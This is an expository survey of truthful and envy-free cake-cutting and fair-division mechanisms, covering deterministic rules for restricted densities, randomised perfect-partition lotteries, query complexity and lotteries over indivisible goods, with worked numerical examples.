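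Bei and colleagues extended their result to more than two agents only where everyone wants an interval that starts at 0. Their rule gives the agents consecutive slots of equal length, as long as possible without any slot extending past the end of its agent's interval. Agents keep their slots, and any agent whose slot reaches the end of their interval leaves. The rule then divides the remaining cake among the others in the same way. If the agents want [0, 0.1], [0, 0.39] and [0, 0.6], in that order, they get total lengths of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.31. In the reverse order, the agent who wants [0, 0.1] gets only a third of it. The paper leaves open whether a truthful and envy-free rule can hand out the whole cake to three or more agents with arbitrary piecewise-uniform densities.

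### Densities that only rise

Agents with piecewise-uniform densities value every part they want at the same rate. Bu and colleagues allow any number of levels of value, but require every density to be monotone in the same direction. Their example is advertising on a web page, where a slot nearer the top is worth more to every advertiser, though advertisers may disagree about how much more.

Suppose all densities rise from left to right. The agents take turns in a fixed order. The rule cuts the cake at agent 1's reported breakpoints and gives agent 1 the leftmost 1/n of each interval. It then cuts what remains at agent 2's breakpoints and gives agent 2 the leftmost 1/(n − 1) of each interval, and so on. The last agent gets the rest. If the densities fall from left to right, each agent takes the rightmost share of each interval instead.

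Suppose agent 1's density is 0.5 on [0, 0.5) and 1 on the rest, and agent 2's is 0.25 on [0, 0.8) and 4 on the rest. Agent 1 gets [0, 0.25) and [0.5, 0.75), worth 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, which is half of agent 1's total of 0.75. Agent 2 gets [0.25, 0.5) and [0.75, 1], worth 0.875 out of a total of 1.

| Breakpoints agent 1 reports | Agent 1 gets | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | [0, 0.25) and [0.5, 0.75) | 0.375 |
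| none | [0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | [0, 0.4) and [0.8, 0.9) | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | [0, 0.25), [0.5, 0.625) and [0.75, 0.875) | 0.375 |

The hidden-breakpoint lie, in the second row, hurts the liar here because the density rises at the breakpoint.

The proof of truthfulness generalises this. Agent i cannot affect what earlier agents took, so the remaining cake is fixed when their turn comes. If agent i is honest, their density is constant on each interval, so receiving 1/(n − i + 1) of its length gives them the same fraction of its value. If they lie, the rule cuts the cake into different intervals but still gives them the leftmost 1/(n − i + 1) of each. Since their density never falls, that part is worth at most the same fraction of the interval's value. They therefore get no more by lying than by being honest.

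Agent i doesn't envy later agents, because each of them gets the same length as agent i from every interval on which agent i's density is constant. Agent i doesn't envy agent i − 1 either. Agent i − 1 took the left end of each interval, which agent i values at no more than the average share of what was left at that point. Agent i values the shares of everyone from agent i onwards equally, so agent i − 1's share can't be worth more to agent i than agent i's own. The same reasoning then applies to agent i − 2, since agent i values no later agent's share above their own, and so on back to agent 1.

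The fixed order matters because agent 2 could exploit it if the rule cut at both agents' breakpoints and always gave agent 2 the right half of each interval. In the example, agent 2 would get 0.5 by reporting truthfully and 0.875 by hiding the breakpoint at 0.8. With two agents, Bu and colleagues' rule prevents this because it does not use agent 2's report.

The drawback is that agent 1 always gets exactly 1/n of the cake's value to them, while later agents usually get more, so everybody would rather go last. If the agents in the example swap places, the one with the steep density goes first and gets only 0.5, while the other gets 60 percent of their total instead of 50. Drawing the order by lot before anyone reports would give the agents equal prospects, and reporting truthfully would still be best in any order.

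Bu and colleagues cite the theorem on anonymity to show that a rule must treat agents unequally, for example by using a fixed order. The theorem applies to monotone densities, since an agent who wants only [0, x] has a density that falls from left to right. However, it covers only rules that hand out the whole cake, as the rule of Bu and colleagues does. When each agent wants an interval that starts at 0, the rule of Chen and colleagues is truthful and anonymous because it discards part of the cake.

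Bu and colleagues' rule is also not Pareto-efficient, and no truthful rule that is even roughly proportional can be, even for monotone densities.

### Lies that move the cut the wrong way

In both domains, an agent's report affects the cuts, but lying never benefits the agent. With piecewise-uniform densities, an agent who hides a length k of uncontested cake gets at most k/2 of contested cake in return. With rising densities, an agent who moves or hides a breakpoint gives up cake they value more for cake they value less.

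Each rule is truthful only because of its restriction on preferences. For example, if agent 1's density fell from left to right, the agent would gain from the hidden-breakpoint lie under the rule for rising densities.

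## How does a randomised rule make every outcome envy-free?

The deterministic rules for piecewise-uniform and monotone densities work because the designer knows something about the agents' tastes in advance. The randomised rule that Mossel and Tamuz and Chen and colleagues found needs no such knowledge. It has three steps:

1. Each agent reports a density.
2. The rule finds a perfect partition for the reports. This consists of n pieces X₁, …, Xₙ that together make up the cake, each worth exactly 1/n of the total to every agent according to that agent's report.
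3. The rule picks one of the possible ways to assign the pieces to the agents, all equally likely, and hands the pieces out.

Each agent's density is scaled so that the whole cake is worth 1 to them. If agent i is honest, then Vᵢ(Xⱼ) = 1/n for every piece Xⱼ, so whatever the draw, agent i values their own piece and everyone else's at exactly 1/n. When all the agents are honest, every outcome is therefore proportional and envy-free.

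Suppose agent i lies. The rule may then find a different partition, X′₁, …, X′ₙ, whose pieces can differ greatly in their true value to agent i. But agent i still gets each piece with probability 1/n, so their expected value is

(1/n)·Vᵢ(X′₁) + … + (1/n)·Vᵢ(X′ₙ) = (1/n)·Vᵢ([0,1]) = 1/n.

The sum simplifies because values are additive and the pieces make up the whole cake whatever anyone reports. Every report gives an agent the same expected value, so no lie can raise it and the rule is truthful in expectation. Mossel and Tamuz point out that honest reporting also removes all risk.

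### What the lottery does and what the partition does

The calculation for a lying agent does not depend on the partition being perfect. Chen and colleagues observe that any rule that chooses a partition from the reports and then assigns the pieces at random is truthful in expectation. Giving the whole cake to a randomly chosen agent is an extreme case, with one piece that contains everything and n − 1 empty ones. Using a perfect partition also makes every outcome envy-free.

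If several partitions are perfect under the agents' reports, the rule can choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest cuts, without giving anyone a reason to lie. The lottery can also be simpler than a random permutation, because the proof needs only that each agent is equally likely to get each piece. With five agents, for example, the rule can arrange them in a circle, assign each a piece, and rotate the pieces by a number of places chosen uniformly from 0 to 4. This uses only five of the 120 possible assignments.

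The lottery must use a perfect partition, in which every piece is worth 1/n to every agent, because an agent who might receive any of the pieces avoids envy in every case only if all the pieces are worth the same to them. Other envy-free allocations can fail when the pieces are reassigned. In the running example, where agent 1 likes the whole cake equally and agent 2 wants only the first tenth, giving agent 2 that tenth and agent 1 the rest is envy-free. But if the lottery swaps the two pieces, agent 1 gets 0.1 and agent 2 gets nothing of value, so each envies the other.

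The perfect partition loses some value. In the running example, both agents get 0.5, although another allocation would give agent 1 0.9 and agent 2 everything they want.

Mossel and Tamuz give another argument for randomising. When all the agents report the same density, a deterministic rule has to give them different pieces based only on their numbering, while a lottery treats them alike.

### Why a perfect partition always exists

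The statistician Ronald Fisher posed essentially the same problem as a puzzle about the Nile, which Mossel and Tamuz quote in a version by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier. Each year the river floods a village's fields, and the value of every plot depends on how high the water rises. The problem is to give each of the k residents land worth exactly 1/k of the total, however high the flood. Each possible height corresponds to an agent, because it determines a valuation of the land. In 1946 Jerzy Neyman proved that such a division exists if the number of heights is finite.

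Dubins and Spanier later derived this from a theorem of Lyapunov about measures that, like the agents' valuations, give no value to single points. We can describe a division of the cake by a table with a row for each agent and a column for each piece, where each entry is the agent's value for the piece. With two agents, putting the whole cake in the first piece gives the table on the left, and putting it in the second piece gives the middle one. The table on the right is the average of the other two.

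| | All in piece 1 | All in piece 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For n agents, there are n divisions in which one piece contains everything, and averaging their tables gives 1/n in every cell. A division with this average table would be a perfect partition.

It remains to show that some division has this average table. With two agents, we can get close by cutting the cake into thin strips and putting them into the two pieces alternately. For any given pair of densities, the value of the odd-numbered strips approaches half the cake's value for both agents as the strips get thinner. Lyapunov's theorem implies that the set of tables that divisions can produce contains every average of its members and every table that its members approach. The table with 1/n in every cell is therefore in the set, so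 some division produces it exactly.

A more direct argument for two agents follows a moving-knife procedure published by Austin in 1982. Agent 1 holds two knives over the cake, the left one at 0 and the right one at the point where the piece between them is worth half the cake to agent 1. Agent 1 then slides both knives to the right, keeping the piece between them worth half to agent 1, until the right knife reaches 1. The final piece is everything that was outside the knives at the start, so if agent 2 valued the starting piece at 0.7, they value the final piece at 0.3. Agent 2's value for the piece between the knives changes without jumps, so at some moment it is exactly 0.5, and both agents then value that piece at half.

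In the running example, agent 1 slides a window of length 0.5. Agent 2 values [0, 0.5] at 1 and [0.5, 1] at 0. The window reaches the right place at [0.05, 0.55], which contains half of the first tenth. The other piece consists of [0, 0.05) and (0.55, 1].

Lyapunov's theorem doesn't limit how complicated the pieces are, but Noga Alon proved in 1987 that (k − 1)·t cuts are always enough to divide the cake into k pieces that all t agents consider equal (Brânzei, 2015, *Computational Fair Division*). No smaller number always works, because if each agent wants a separate stretch of the cake, each stretch has to contain k − 1 cuts.

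For n agents and n pieces, n(n − 1) cuts are enough. The five people who needed 96 cuts to share a day of one-hour slots could therefore do it with at most 20, whatever their preferences.

### Constructing one from the reports

Neyman's proof and the argument from Lyapunov's theorem show that a perfect partition exists, but not where to cut. For this reason, Mossel and Tamuz put "mechanism" in quotation marks when they introduce the rule. When the densities have a simple form, the designer can calculate the cuts directly.

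For piecewise-constant densities, the rule that splits every interval between breakpoints into n equal lengths already produces a perfect partition. Its defect was that it gave agents the parts in a fixed order, and drawing lots for the pieces fixes this.

Chen and colleagues also give a construction for piecewise-linear densities, which can slope up or down within each interval. Pieces of equal length can then differ in value, because an agent whose density rises values the right half of an interval more than the left. The rule therefore cuts each interval between breakpoints into 2n slices of equal length and pairs the first with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. Each of the n pairs is worth 1/n of the interval's value to every agent.

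To see why, take an interval that starts at s and has length L, and suppose an agent's density on it is p + qx. Each slice has width w = L/(2n). A straight-line density has its average over a slice at the slice's midpoint, so the slice is worth w times the density there. The midpoint of slice k is s + (k − ½)w, and the midpoint of its partner, slice 2n − k + 1, is s + (2n − k + ½)w. The two midpoints add up to 2s + 2nw = 2s + L, so the pair is worth

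w · [2p + q(2s + L)].

The slice number k has dropped out, so an agent values all n pairs equally. If the density rises, the early slice of a pair is worth less than the average slice by the same amount that the late one is worth more. The cuts don't depend on p and q, so this holds for every agent, even if their p and q differ.

Suppose agent 1's density is 2x and agent 2's is 2 on [0, 0.4) and 1/3 on [0.4, 1], so each agent values the whole cake at 1. The only breakpoint is at 0.4, so the rule cuts [0, 0.4) into four slices of length 0.1 and [0.4, 1] into four slices of length 0.15. The outer slices of both intervals form one piece, and the inner slices form the other. The first two rows of the table show the result. In the last two rows, agent 2 hides the breakpoint by reporting a uniform density, so the rule treats the whole cake as one interval and cuts it into four slices of length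 0.25.

| Agent 2 reports | Piece | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true density | [0, 0.1), [0.3, 0.55) and [0.85, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their true density | [0.1, 0.3) and [0.55, 0.85) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A uniform density | [0, 0.25) and [0.75, 1] | 0.5 | 0.583 |
| A uniform density | [0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.417 |

If the rule always gave agent 2 the outer slices, this lie would raise their value from 0.5 to 0.583. With a coin toss, they get either 0.583 or 0.417, which average to 0.5.

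The pairing only works for linear densities. If there are two agents and one has density x², the outer two quarters of the cake are worth about 59 percent of the total to that agent and the middle half 41 percent. For quadratic densities, we can instead cut the interval into eight equal slices and put slices 1, 4, 6 and 7 in one piece and slices 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the other. The value of a slice is then a quadratic function of its number. Both sets of numbers add up to 18, and both sets of squares add up to 102, so the two pieces are worth the same.

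Mossel and Tamuz adapt the rule to goods that come in many small units, such as the minutes in a booking system. Each agent gives every unit a whole-number score from 1 to M. The rule groups units that have the same combination of scores from the agents, divides each group randomly into equal parts, and assigns any leftover units at random. Every unit is equally likely to go to each agent, so again no report changes anyone's expected value. Two agents who use scores from 1 to 10 create at most 100 groups with at most one leftover each, so when there are many thousands of units, an honest agent is sure to get very nearly half the total value, as that agent values the units.

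### Can a liar hurt the honest agents?

In the table, agent 1 gets exactly 0.5 in all four rows. This holds in general, because the rule makes every piece worth 1/n to each agent according to that agent's own report. An honest agent reports their true density, so every piece is worth 1/n to them, whatever the others report.

A false report can leave only the liar envious or with less than a fair share. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Ianovski, 2011) argues instead that if one agent is willing to gamble on a false density, the partition will not be perfect, and the sincere agents could lose envy-freeness and proportionality. The partition in the last two rows is indeed not perfect for the true density of agent 2, who lied. But although a lie can move the cuts, the pieces remain equal in value to every agent who reported truthfully.

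The guarantee holds even if all the other agents lie and plan their lies together. Ianovski quotes Steinhaus claiming the same protection for the classical division methods, which secure a fair share for anyone who follows the instructions, even against "a conspiracy of all other partners". An honest cutter in cut-and-choose has this protection, but can often get more by lying. Under the randomised rule, an agent who lies gets the same value on average as by telling the truth.

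If both agents lie, neither is guaranteed an envy-free share. Suppose agent 1's density is 1 on the left half of the cake and 0.5 on the right, agent 2's is the reverse, and both report uniform densities. If the rule cuts the cake into its left and right halves, the lottery gives both agents either the half they prefer, worth two thirds of their total value, or the other half, worth one third. Honest reports would have guaranteed each agent a share worth exactly half.

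### Finding the pieces by asking questions

The explicit constructions need complete reports because the rule depends on every breakpoint. If the densities are too complicated to write down, the designer can ask Eval and Cut queries instead, as in the Robertson–Webb model, but no finite number of queries can locate the breakpoints exactly. Ianovski shows, for example, that for any finite list of answers from an agent who values the whole cake uniformly, another agent could give the same answers while placing no value on small gaps scattered across the cake.

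Robertson and Webb proved in 1997 that no finite protocol can always find a perfect partition, even for two agents. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, show that this remains true when the protocol already knows one agent's density. In their version, agent 1 values the cake by length, and the protocol has to find a piece of length 0.5 that agent 2, whose density is hidden, values at exactly 0.5.

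Their proof imagines an opponent who makes up agent 2's density while the questions come in, keeping every new answer consistent with the earlier ones. For example, the protocol might begin by asking what [0, 0.5] is worth, and the opponent answers 0.51. The protocol then asks where to cut so that the part on the left is worth exactly 0.5, and the opponent answers 0.49. The protocol now knows the following about three intervals:

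| Interval | Length | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.49] | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| [0.49, 0.5] | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.49 |

No combination of these intervals has both length 0.5 and value 0.5, and the opponent can keep this true after every question. Each new answer splits one interval in two. If the protocol chose the point, the lengths are fixed and the opponent decides how to divide the value. Each combination of length 0.5 then rules out at most one division, the one that would make the combination worth 0.5. If the protocol instead chose the value, the opponent decides where the point goes, and each combination worth 0.5 rules out at most one position. There are finitely many combinations and infinitely many choices, so the opponent always has a choice that isn't ruled out.

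When the protocol announces its division, the opponent treats any new cut points as further questions. The announced pieces are then combinations of known intervals, and neither piece has both length 0.5 and value 0.5. The protocol therefore either fails or never stops. If it stops, the density the opponent has invented has finitely many levels, so no protocol with a fixed limit on its number of questions can succeed even for piecewise-constant densities.

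Chen and colleagues found it unsurprising that perfect partitions were hard to construct, because every perfect partition is envy-free and no bounded protocol for envy-free division among larger groups existed at the time. That explanation no longer holds, because Aziz's protocol finds an envy-free division with a number of queries that depends only on n. *On hierarchies of fairness notions in cake cutting* reports that a proportional division takes on the order of n log n queries. For a perfect partition, no number of queries that depends only on n is enough.

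Every agent must value all the pieces exactly equally. One agent's answers to Cut queries can produce pieces that this agent values equally, but the other agents will usually value them unequally. An envy-free division can still use such pieces if the others can take ones they prefer. Moving knives avoid the problem because they pass through every position. Kawase and colleagues show that if a protocol may also use queries that move two knives continuously, one such query is enough to find the two pieces in their two-agent problem.

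### Nearly perfect partitions

A finite number of questions is enough if each piece only has to be worth within ε of 1/n to every agent. *Which Unbounded Protocol for Envy Free Cake Cutting is Better?* (2015) describes such a protocol by Robertson and Webb, in which one agent values all the pieces exactly equally. Brânzei and Miltersen prove in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* that every deterministic truthful protocol leaves some hungry agent with nothing. In contrast, their randomised protocol combines a nearly perfect partition with a lottery.

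As Brânzei describes the protocol, every agent first marks the cake into K cells worth 1/K each to that agent, where K is 2n(n − 1)/ε, rounded up. The protocol then searches through all the ways to divide the cake with at most n(n − 1) cuts at these marks until it finds one whose pieces are all worth close to 1/n to every agent, estimating the values from the number of cells in each piece. It assigns these pieces to the agents by a random permutation.

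The search succeeds because, by Alon's theorem, an exact perfect partition with at most n(n − 1) cuts exists, although the protocol can't find it. Shifting one of its cuts to the nearest mark on one side changes any agent's value for a piece by at most 1/K, since the stretch between two neighbouring marks lies within a single cell of each agent. Together, the shifts therefore change a piece's value by at most n(n − 1)/K, which is at most ε/2. The rest of the margin allows for errors in estimating values from the marks.

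Each honest agent ends up with a piece worth between 1/n − ε and 1/n + ε, and values anyone else's piece at no more than 2ε above their own. Although the fairness is approximate, the rule is still exactly truthful. An agent's answers affect only the partition, and the lottery gives each agent an expected value of exactly 1/n whatever the partition is, so no answer can raise it.

In Brânzei's theorem, the number of queries is on the order of n²/ε. Her algorithm asks each agent that many, so the total for n agents is on the order of n³/ε. With two agents and ε = 0.01, each agent makes 400 marks, and there are about 320,000 pairs of marks to consider. With five agents there are 20,000 marks in total, and about 4 × 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 20 of them. It is practical to ask all the questions, but not to search through every possible division.

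Two agents can do much better by imitating the moving knives. The protocol tracks a range of positions for the left knife and a matching range for the right knife. Agent 2 values the piece between the knives at more than half at one end of the ranges and less than half at the other. In each round, agent 2 marks the middle, by value, of whichever range is worth more to them. Agent 1 then says where the other knife must be for agent 1 to value the piece between the knives at exactly half, and agent 2 evaluates that piece. The protocol keeps the part of the ranges in which agent 2's value for the piece still crosses one half. The combined value of the ranges to agent 2 at least halves every two rounds, so 14 rounds of a few questions each bring agent 2's value for the piece within 0.01 of half.

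The number of questions in this search grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and a lower bound shows that no method can make it grow more slowly. For two agents and partitions with two cuts, *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) constructs an opponent who starts with the left cut confined to [0.2, 0.3] and the right cut to [0.7, 0.8]. Each answer shrinks the agents' values for these intervals by at most a constant factor, and no acceptable partition can appear until the smaller of the two values falls to about a thousand times ε. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore requires at least a fixed number of extra questions.

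## In what sense is the randomised rule truthful?

The randomised rule divides the cake into a perfect partition and assigns the pieces by lot, so no report changes an agent's expected value. But an agent who knew the lottery result in advance could gain by lying. Suppose agent 1's density is 1.6 on the left half of the cake and 0.4 on the right half, and agent 2's density is 1 everywhere. The rule splits each interval between breakpoints into a left and a right part, and a coin toss decides who gets the left parts. If agent 1 reports honestly, it gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 however the coin lands. If agent 1 hides the breakpoint at 0.5, the rule cuts the cake in the middle, and agent 1 gets either the left half, worth 0.8, or the right half, worth 0.2.

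If agent 1 learned that the coin would give them the left parts, they would hide the breakpoint. The agents must therefore hand in their reports before anyone tosses the coin.

### Two kinds of truthfulness

*On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) gives the standard definitions. A randomised rule is universally truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful rules, so honesty is optimal even for an agent who knows the draw. The perfect-partition rule is truthful in expectation, which requires only that honesty be optimal on average over the draw. Universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation, because an agent who can't gain from a lie under any draw can't gain on average. The example above shows that the converse is false.

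Dobzinski and Dughmi proved that, in a certain kind of auction of many identical items, fast rules can do better if they only have to be truthful in expectation. Any universally truthful rule that guarantees noticeably more than half of the greatest possible total value needs an impractical amount of communication, while a fast rule that is truthful in expectation gets as close to the maximum as desired. The gap in their auction is only about speed, since a slow deterministic truthful rule finds the best allocation, but on a cake extra time doesn't close the gap.

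### Why both conditions cannot hold in every outcome

The impossibility theorem for deterministic rules has a short corollary:

*No universally truthful rule for two agents is proportional in every outcome.*

No universally truthful rule can be proportional in every outcome. Suppose one were. Once the result of the draw is fixed, for example as a particular sequence of coin tosses, the rule becomes a deterministic function from reports to allocations. This function is truthful because the rule is universally truthful, and proportional because every outcome is. But Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule is both. The same argument applies to their result on approximate fairness, so no universally truthful rule can guarantee both agents 48.8 percent of the cake in every outcome.

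Before anyone had proved the impossibility theorem, Chen and colleagues observed that randomness adds nothing if fairness and truthfulness must both hold in every outcome. Randomness helps achieve fairness in every outcome only because it allows a weaker truthfulness condition.

A universally truthful rule can still be nearly fair in almost every outcome if the agents' densities are not too high. Suppose the rule cuts the cake into a million equal strips and assigns each by a fair coin toss, ignoring the reports. If the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent and neither density exceeds 10, an agent's chance of getting less than 0.49 is below one in a hundred million, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random amounts. Each sequence of tosses would be very unfair to an agent who wanted only the strips that went to the other, so the corollary holds. But the agents'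 tastes are fixed before the tosses, so such a match is extremely unlikely. Without a limit on the densities, an agent might want only one strip, and would then get everything or nothing.

### The whole cake to one random agent

Chen and colleagues also consider the reverse combination, fairness on average with truthfulness in every outcome. Giving the whole cake to a random agent achieves this trivially. Every agent has the same chance of winning, and reports don't affect who gets the cake, so even an agent who knows the draw can't gain by lying.

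| Property | Perfect partition, assigned by lot | Whole cake to a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful in expectation | yes | yes |
| Universally truthful | no | yes |
| Envy-free ex ante | yes | yes |
| Envy-free ex post | yes | no |

Under both rules, each agent receives any given point of the cake with probability 1/n. The rules differ only in which points an agent receives together.

Chen and colleagues prefer a rule that is fair in every outcome and truthful on average. Agents choose their reports before the draw, when expected value is a natural guide, but they must keep the allocation that the draw produces.

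### A lie as a gamble

By lying to the randomised rule, an agent can swap a guaranteed share worth 1/n for a gamble with the same average value. Whether the agent wants the gamble depends on their attitude to risk. Let u(x) be the agent's satisfaction with a share worth x, and suppose the agent judges a gamble by the average of u over its outcomes. The agent is risk-averse if u is concave (its graph bends downwards), risk-neutral if the graph is a straight line, and risk-seeking if it bends upwards. We assume that u is increasing, so the agent prefers the same pieces as before and the fairness tests don't change.

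Let X be the value a liar gets, which is random with mean 1/n. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent at 1/n, so if s is the slope there,

u(X) ≤ u(1/n) + s · (X − 1/n).

The last term averages to zero because X has mean 1/n, so E[u(X)] ≤ u(1/n), which is Jensen's inequality. An honest agent is sure to get satisfaction u(1/n), so no risk-averse agent gains by lying. If the graph of u has no straight stretches, the agent strictly loses whenever the lie makes the pieces differ in their true value to that agent. For a risk-seeking agent, the inequality is reversed.

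The table shows what this means for agent 1's lie, which replaces 0.5 with an equal chance of 0.8 or 0.2.

| u(x) | Satisfaction if honest | Average satisfaction if lying | Certain share as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.45 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.583 |

An agent can be risk-seeking without any taste for gambling. Suppose agent 1 is a research group that needs 60 percent of the server time, by its own measure, to finish an experiment, and can do nothing with less. The group is certain to fail if it reports honestly, but has an even chance of finishing the experiment if it tells the lie.

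Truthfulness in expectation does not by itself protect risk-averse agents. Suppose a rule makes a perfect partition if both agents report uniform densities, and otherwise gives the whole cake to one of them at random. Every report gives an agent an expected value of 0.5, so the rule is truthful in expectation. But if agent 1 reports honestly, it now gets a value of 1 or 0, and its average satisfaction under the square-root function is 0.5. It can raise this to 0.671 by reporting a uniform density.

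Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, show how to repair any such rule using payments. The organiser pays each agent their expected payoff minus their actual payoff, both calculated from their report. An honest agent then faces no risk, and by Jensen's inequality no risk-averse agent gains by lying. The organiser doesn't need to know how risk-averse the agents are. The perfect partition has the same effect without payments, because it makes an honest agent's value certain.

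Researchers have often defended universal truthfulness as a protection for risk-averse agents, but Dughmi and Peres argue that it is stronger than that purpose requires. Under a universally truthful rule, whatever the draw, an agent gets at least as much by being honest as by lying, so honesty is best for any increasing utility function u. The extra strength matters only if some agents may be risk-seeking.

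### An incentive that is only indifference

A risk-neutral agent does exactly as well by reporting honestly as by making any other report. This satisfies the definition of truthfulness, but any small motive can lead the agent to misreport. For example, they may not want to work out their density, or may prefer to hide it from a competitor.

Equal splitting of homogeneous goods also leaves agents indifferent about what they report, but this doesn't matter there because the rule ignores their reports. The randomised rule guarantees each agent a fair share only if that agent reports honestly. If agent 1 reports a uniform density to save effort, they have an even chance of ending up with 0.2.

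Mossel and Tamuz expect risk aversion to make agents report honestly, but it gives them very little reason to avoid small lies. With the square-root function, a lie that replaces a share of 0.5 with an equal chance of 0.51 or 0.49 is as good as a certain share of 0.49995, so the agent loses the equivalent of only 0.00005 of the cake. An agent would probably report roughly if doing so saved any effort.

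### Who draws the lots?

Bu and colleagues object that a trustworthy source of randomness is costly, and that agents who do badly in a draw may feel unfairly treated. The second objection is serious for the rule that gives everything to one agent, but weak for the perfect partition, where an honest agent values all the pieces equally. For the same reason, an organiser who rigs the draw can't reduce an honest agent's value.

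A rigged draw does affect the incentive to be honest. Suppose agent 1 believes that the coin will give them the left parts with probability p. Hiding the breakpoint then has an expected value of

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is more than 0.5 as soon as p is more than 0.5. A risk-neutral agent who puts the chance at 51 percent expects 0.506 from the lie. An agent with the square-root function would lie only if p were above about 0.58.

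Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, suggest that a rule should output the full list of possible allocations with their probabilities. The agents can then check the list and make the random draw together. For a cake, the organiser could publish the pieces once all the reports are final, leaving the agents to choose one of n rotations at random. Each agent could secretly write down a number from 0 to n − 1. They would then reveal the numbers at the same moment, add them up and take the remainder after dividing by n. If at least one agent picks uniformly at random and independently of the others, all n results are equally likely, so an agent who does this doesn't have to trust the others.

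### Goods that cannot be cut

Lotteries are even more useful for indivisible goods, such as paintings. A rule can give agent i good g with probability xᵢ(g). If values are additive, the agent's expected value follows the formula for homogeneous divisible goods, with probabilities in place of fractions. Any truthful rule for choosing the fractions therefore becomes a lottery that is truthful in expectation. Everyone knows the list of goods in advance, so agents have no breakpoints to hide.

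Fairness in every outcome is harder, because if two agents want the same painting, one of them gets nothing. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, such as envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). An allocation is EF1 if any agent's envy of another would disappear after removing some single good from the other's bundle.

Deterministic truthful rules fail even these tests. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, describe all such rules for two agents, using a characterisation by Amanatidis and colleagues. Each rule divides the goods into groups in advance. In some groups, one agent picks a bundle from a fixed menu and the other gets the rest. In the others, each agent starts with a fixed bundle, and they swap if both prefer to. In *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024), Bu and Tao deduce that no such rule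 can always prevent envy, even after adding any fixed number of goods to the envious agent's bundle and removing any fixed number from the other's. Babaioff and colleagues point out that these impossibilities also apply to universally truthful rules, by the same reasoning as for the cake.

### Tossing a coin between two bundles

For two agents, Bu and Tao's rule divides the goods into two bundles such that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets which bundle, then tosses a coin to assign them. Each agent gets each good with probability one half, whatever they report, so the rule is truthful in expectation.

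One way to find the bundles is to have each agent rank the goods and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, adding a worthless good if the number is odd. If we draw a line between the goods in each pair, every good has one line from each agent, so the lines form loops that alternate between the agents and therefore have even length. Putting the goods in each loop alternately into the two bundles then splits every pair. Whichever bundle an agent gets, their good from each pair is worth at least as much to them as the other bundle's good from the next pair, so the other bundle is worth more to them by at most the value of its good from the first pair.

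An honest agent's value is no longer certain here, so the argument from Jensen's inequality fails. Suppose both agents value goods a, b, c and d at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the rule puts a and c in one bundle and b and d in the other. An honest agent gets a bundle worth 6 or 4. If agent 1 claims to rank the goods a, c, b, d, the loop becomes a, c, d, b, and the bundles become a with d and b with c. Both are worth 5, so a risk-averse agent would lie.

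With three agents, a rule that gives everyone an equal chance of each good cannot always be EF1. In Bu and Tao's example, the agents value four goods at (2, 1, 4, 4), (1, 2, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 2, 1). An agent who gets none of their three favourite goods has at most a good worth 1, and somebody else has at least two of those favourites, so EF1 fails. Each agent must therefore get at least one favourite in every outcome, and since they get one on average, they must always get exactly one. Agent 3 must sometimes get the third good. If agent 3 also gets the fourth, agents 1 and 2 envy them even after one good is removed. Otherwise, suppose agent 1 gets the fourth, since agents 1 and 2 are in symmetrical positions. The first good must then go to agent 2, because it is a favourite of agents 1 and 3, who already have one each. The second must also go to agent 2, because it is the only favourite left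 for them. Agent 3 values these two goods at 4 each and holds only a good worth 2, so they envy agent 2 even after one is removed.

Bu and Tao therefore use unequal probabilities for three agents. Their rule is truthful in expectation, and any envy disappears if the envious agent gains one good and the envied agent loses one. For n agents, equal probabilities are enough if the test allows adding (n − 1)² goods to the envious agent's bundle and removing n − 1 from the envied agent's, whatever the total number of goods.

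### Guaranteeing a fraction of the maximin share

An agent's maximin share (MMS) is the most they could be sure of if they divided the goods into one bundle per agent and received the worst one. With two agents and goods worth 10, 1 and 1, it is 2. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that with two agents and m goods, no deterministic truthful rule that hands out everything guarantees each agent more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their maximin share, where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. The limit is a fifth for ten goods and a fiftieth for a hundred.

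Equal probabilities do better. Bu and Tao show that a lottery giving each agent every good with probability 1/n can guarantee everyone 1/n of their maximin share in every outcome. An example with ten agents and nineteen goods shows why it can't guarantee more. Agent 1 values the first nine goods at 1 each and the other ten at 0.1 each, while everyone else values only the last ten, at 1 each. Everyone's maximin share is 1. Agent 1 gets each of the first nine goods with probability 1/10, or 0.9 goods on average, so they sometimes get none. The other nine agents each need one of the last ten goods to get anything they value. That leaves agent 1 at most one good worth 0.1, a tenth of their maximin share.

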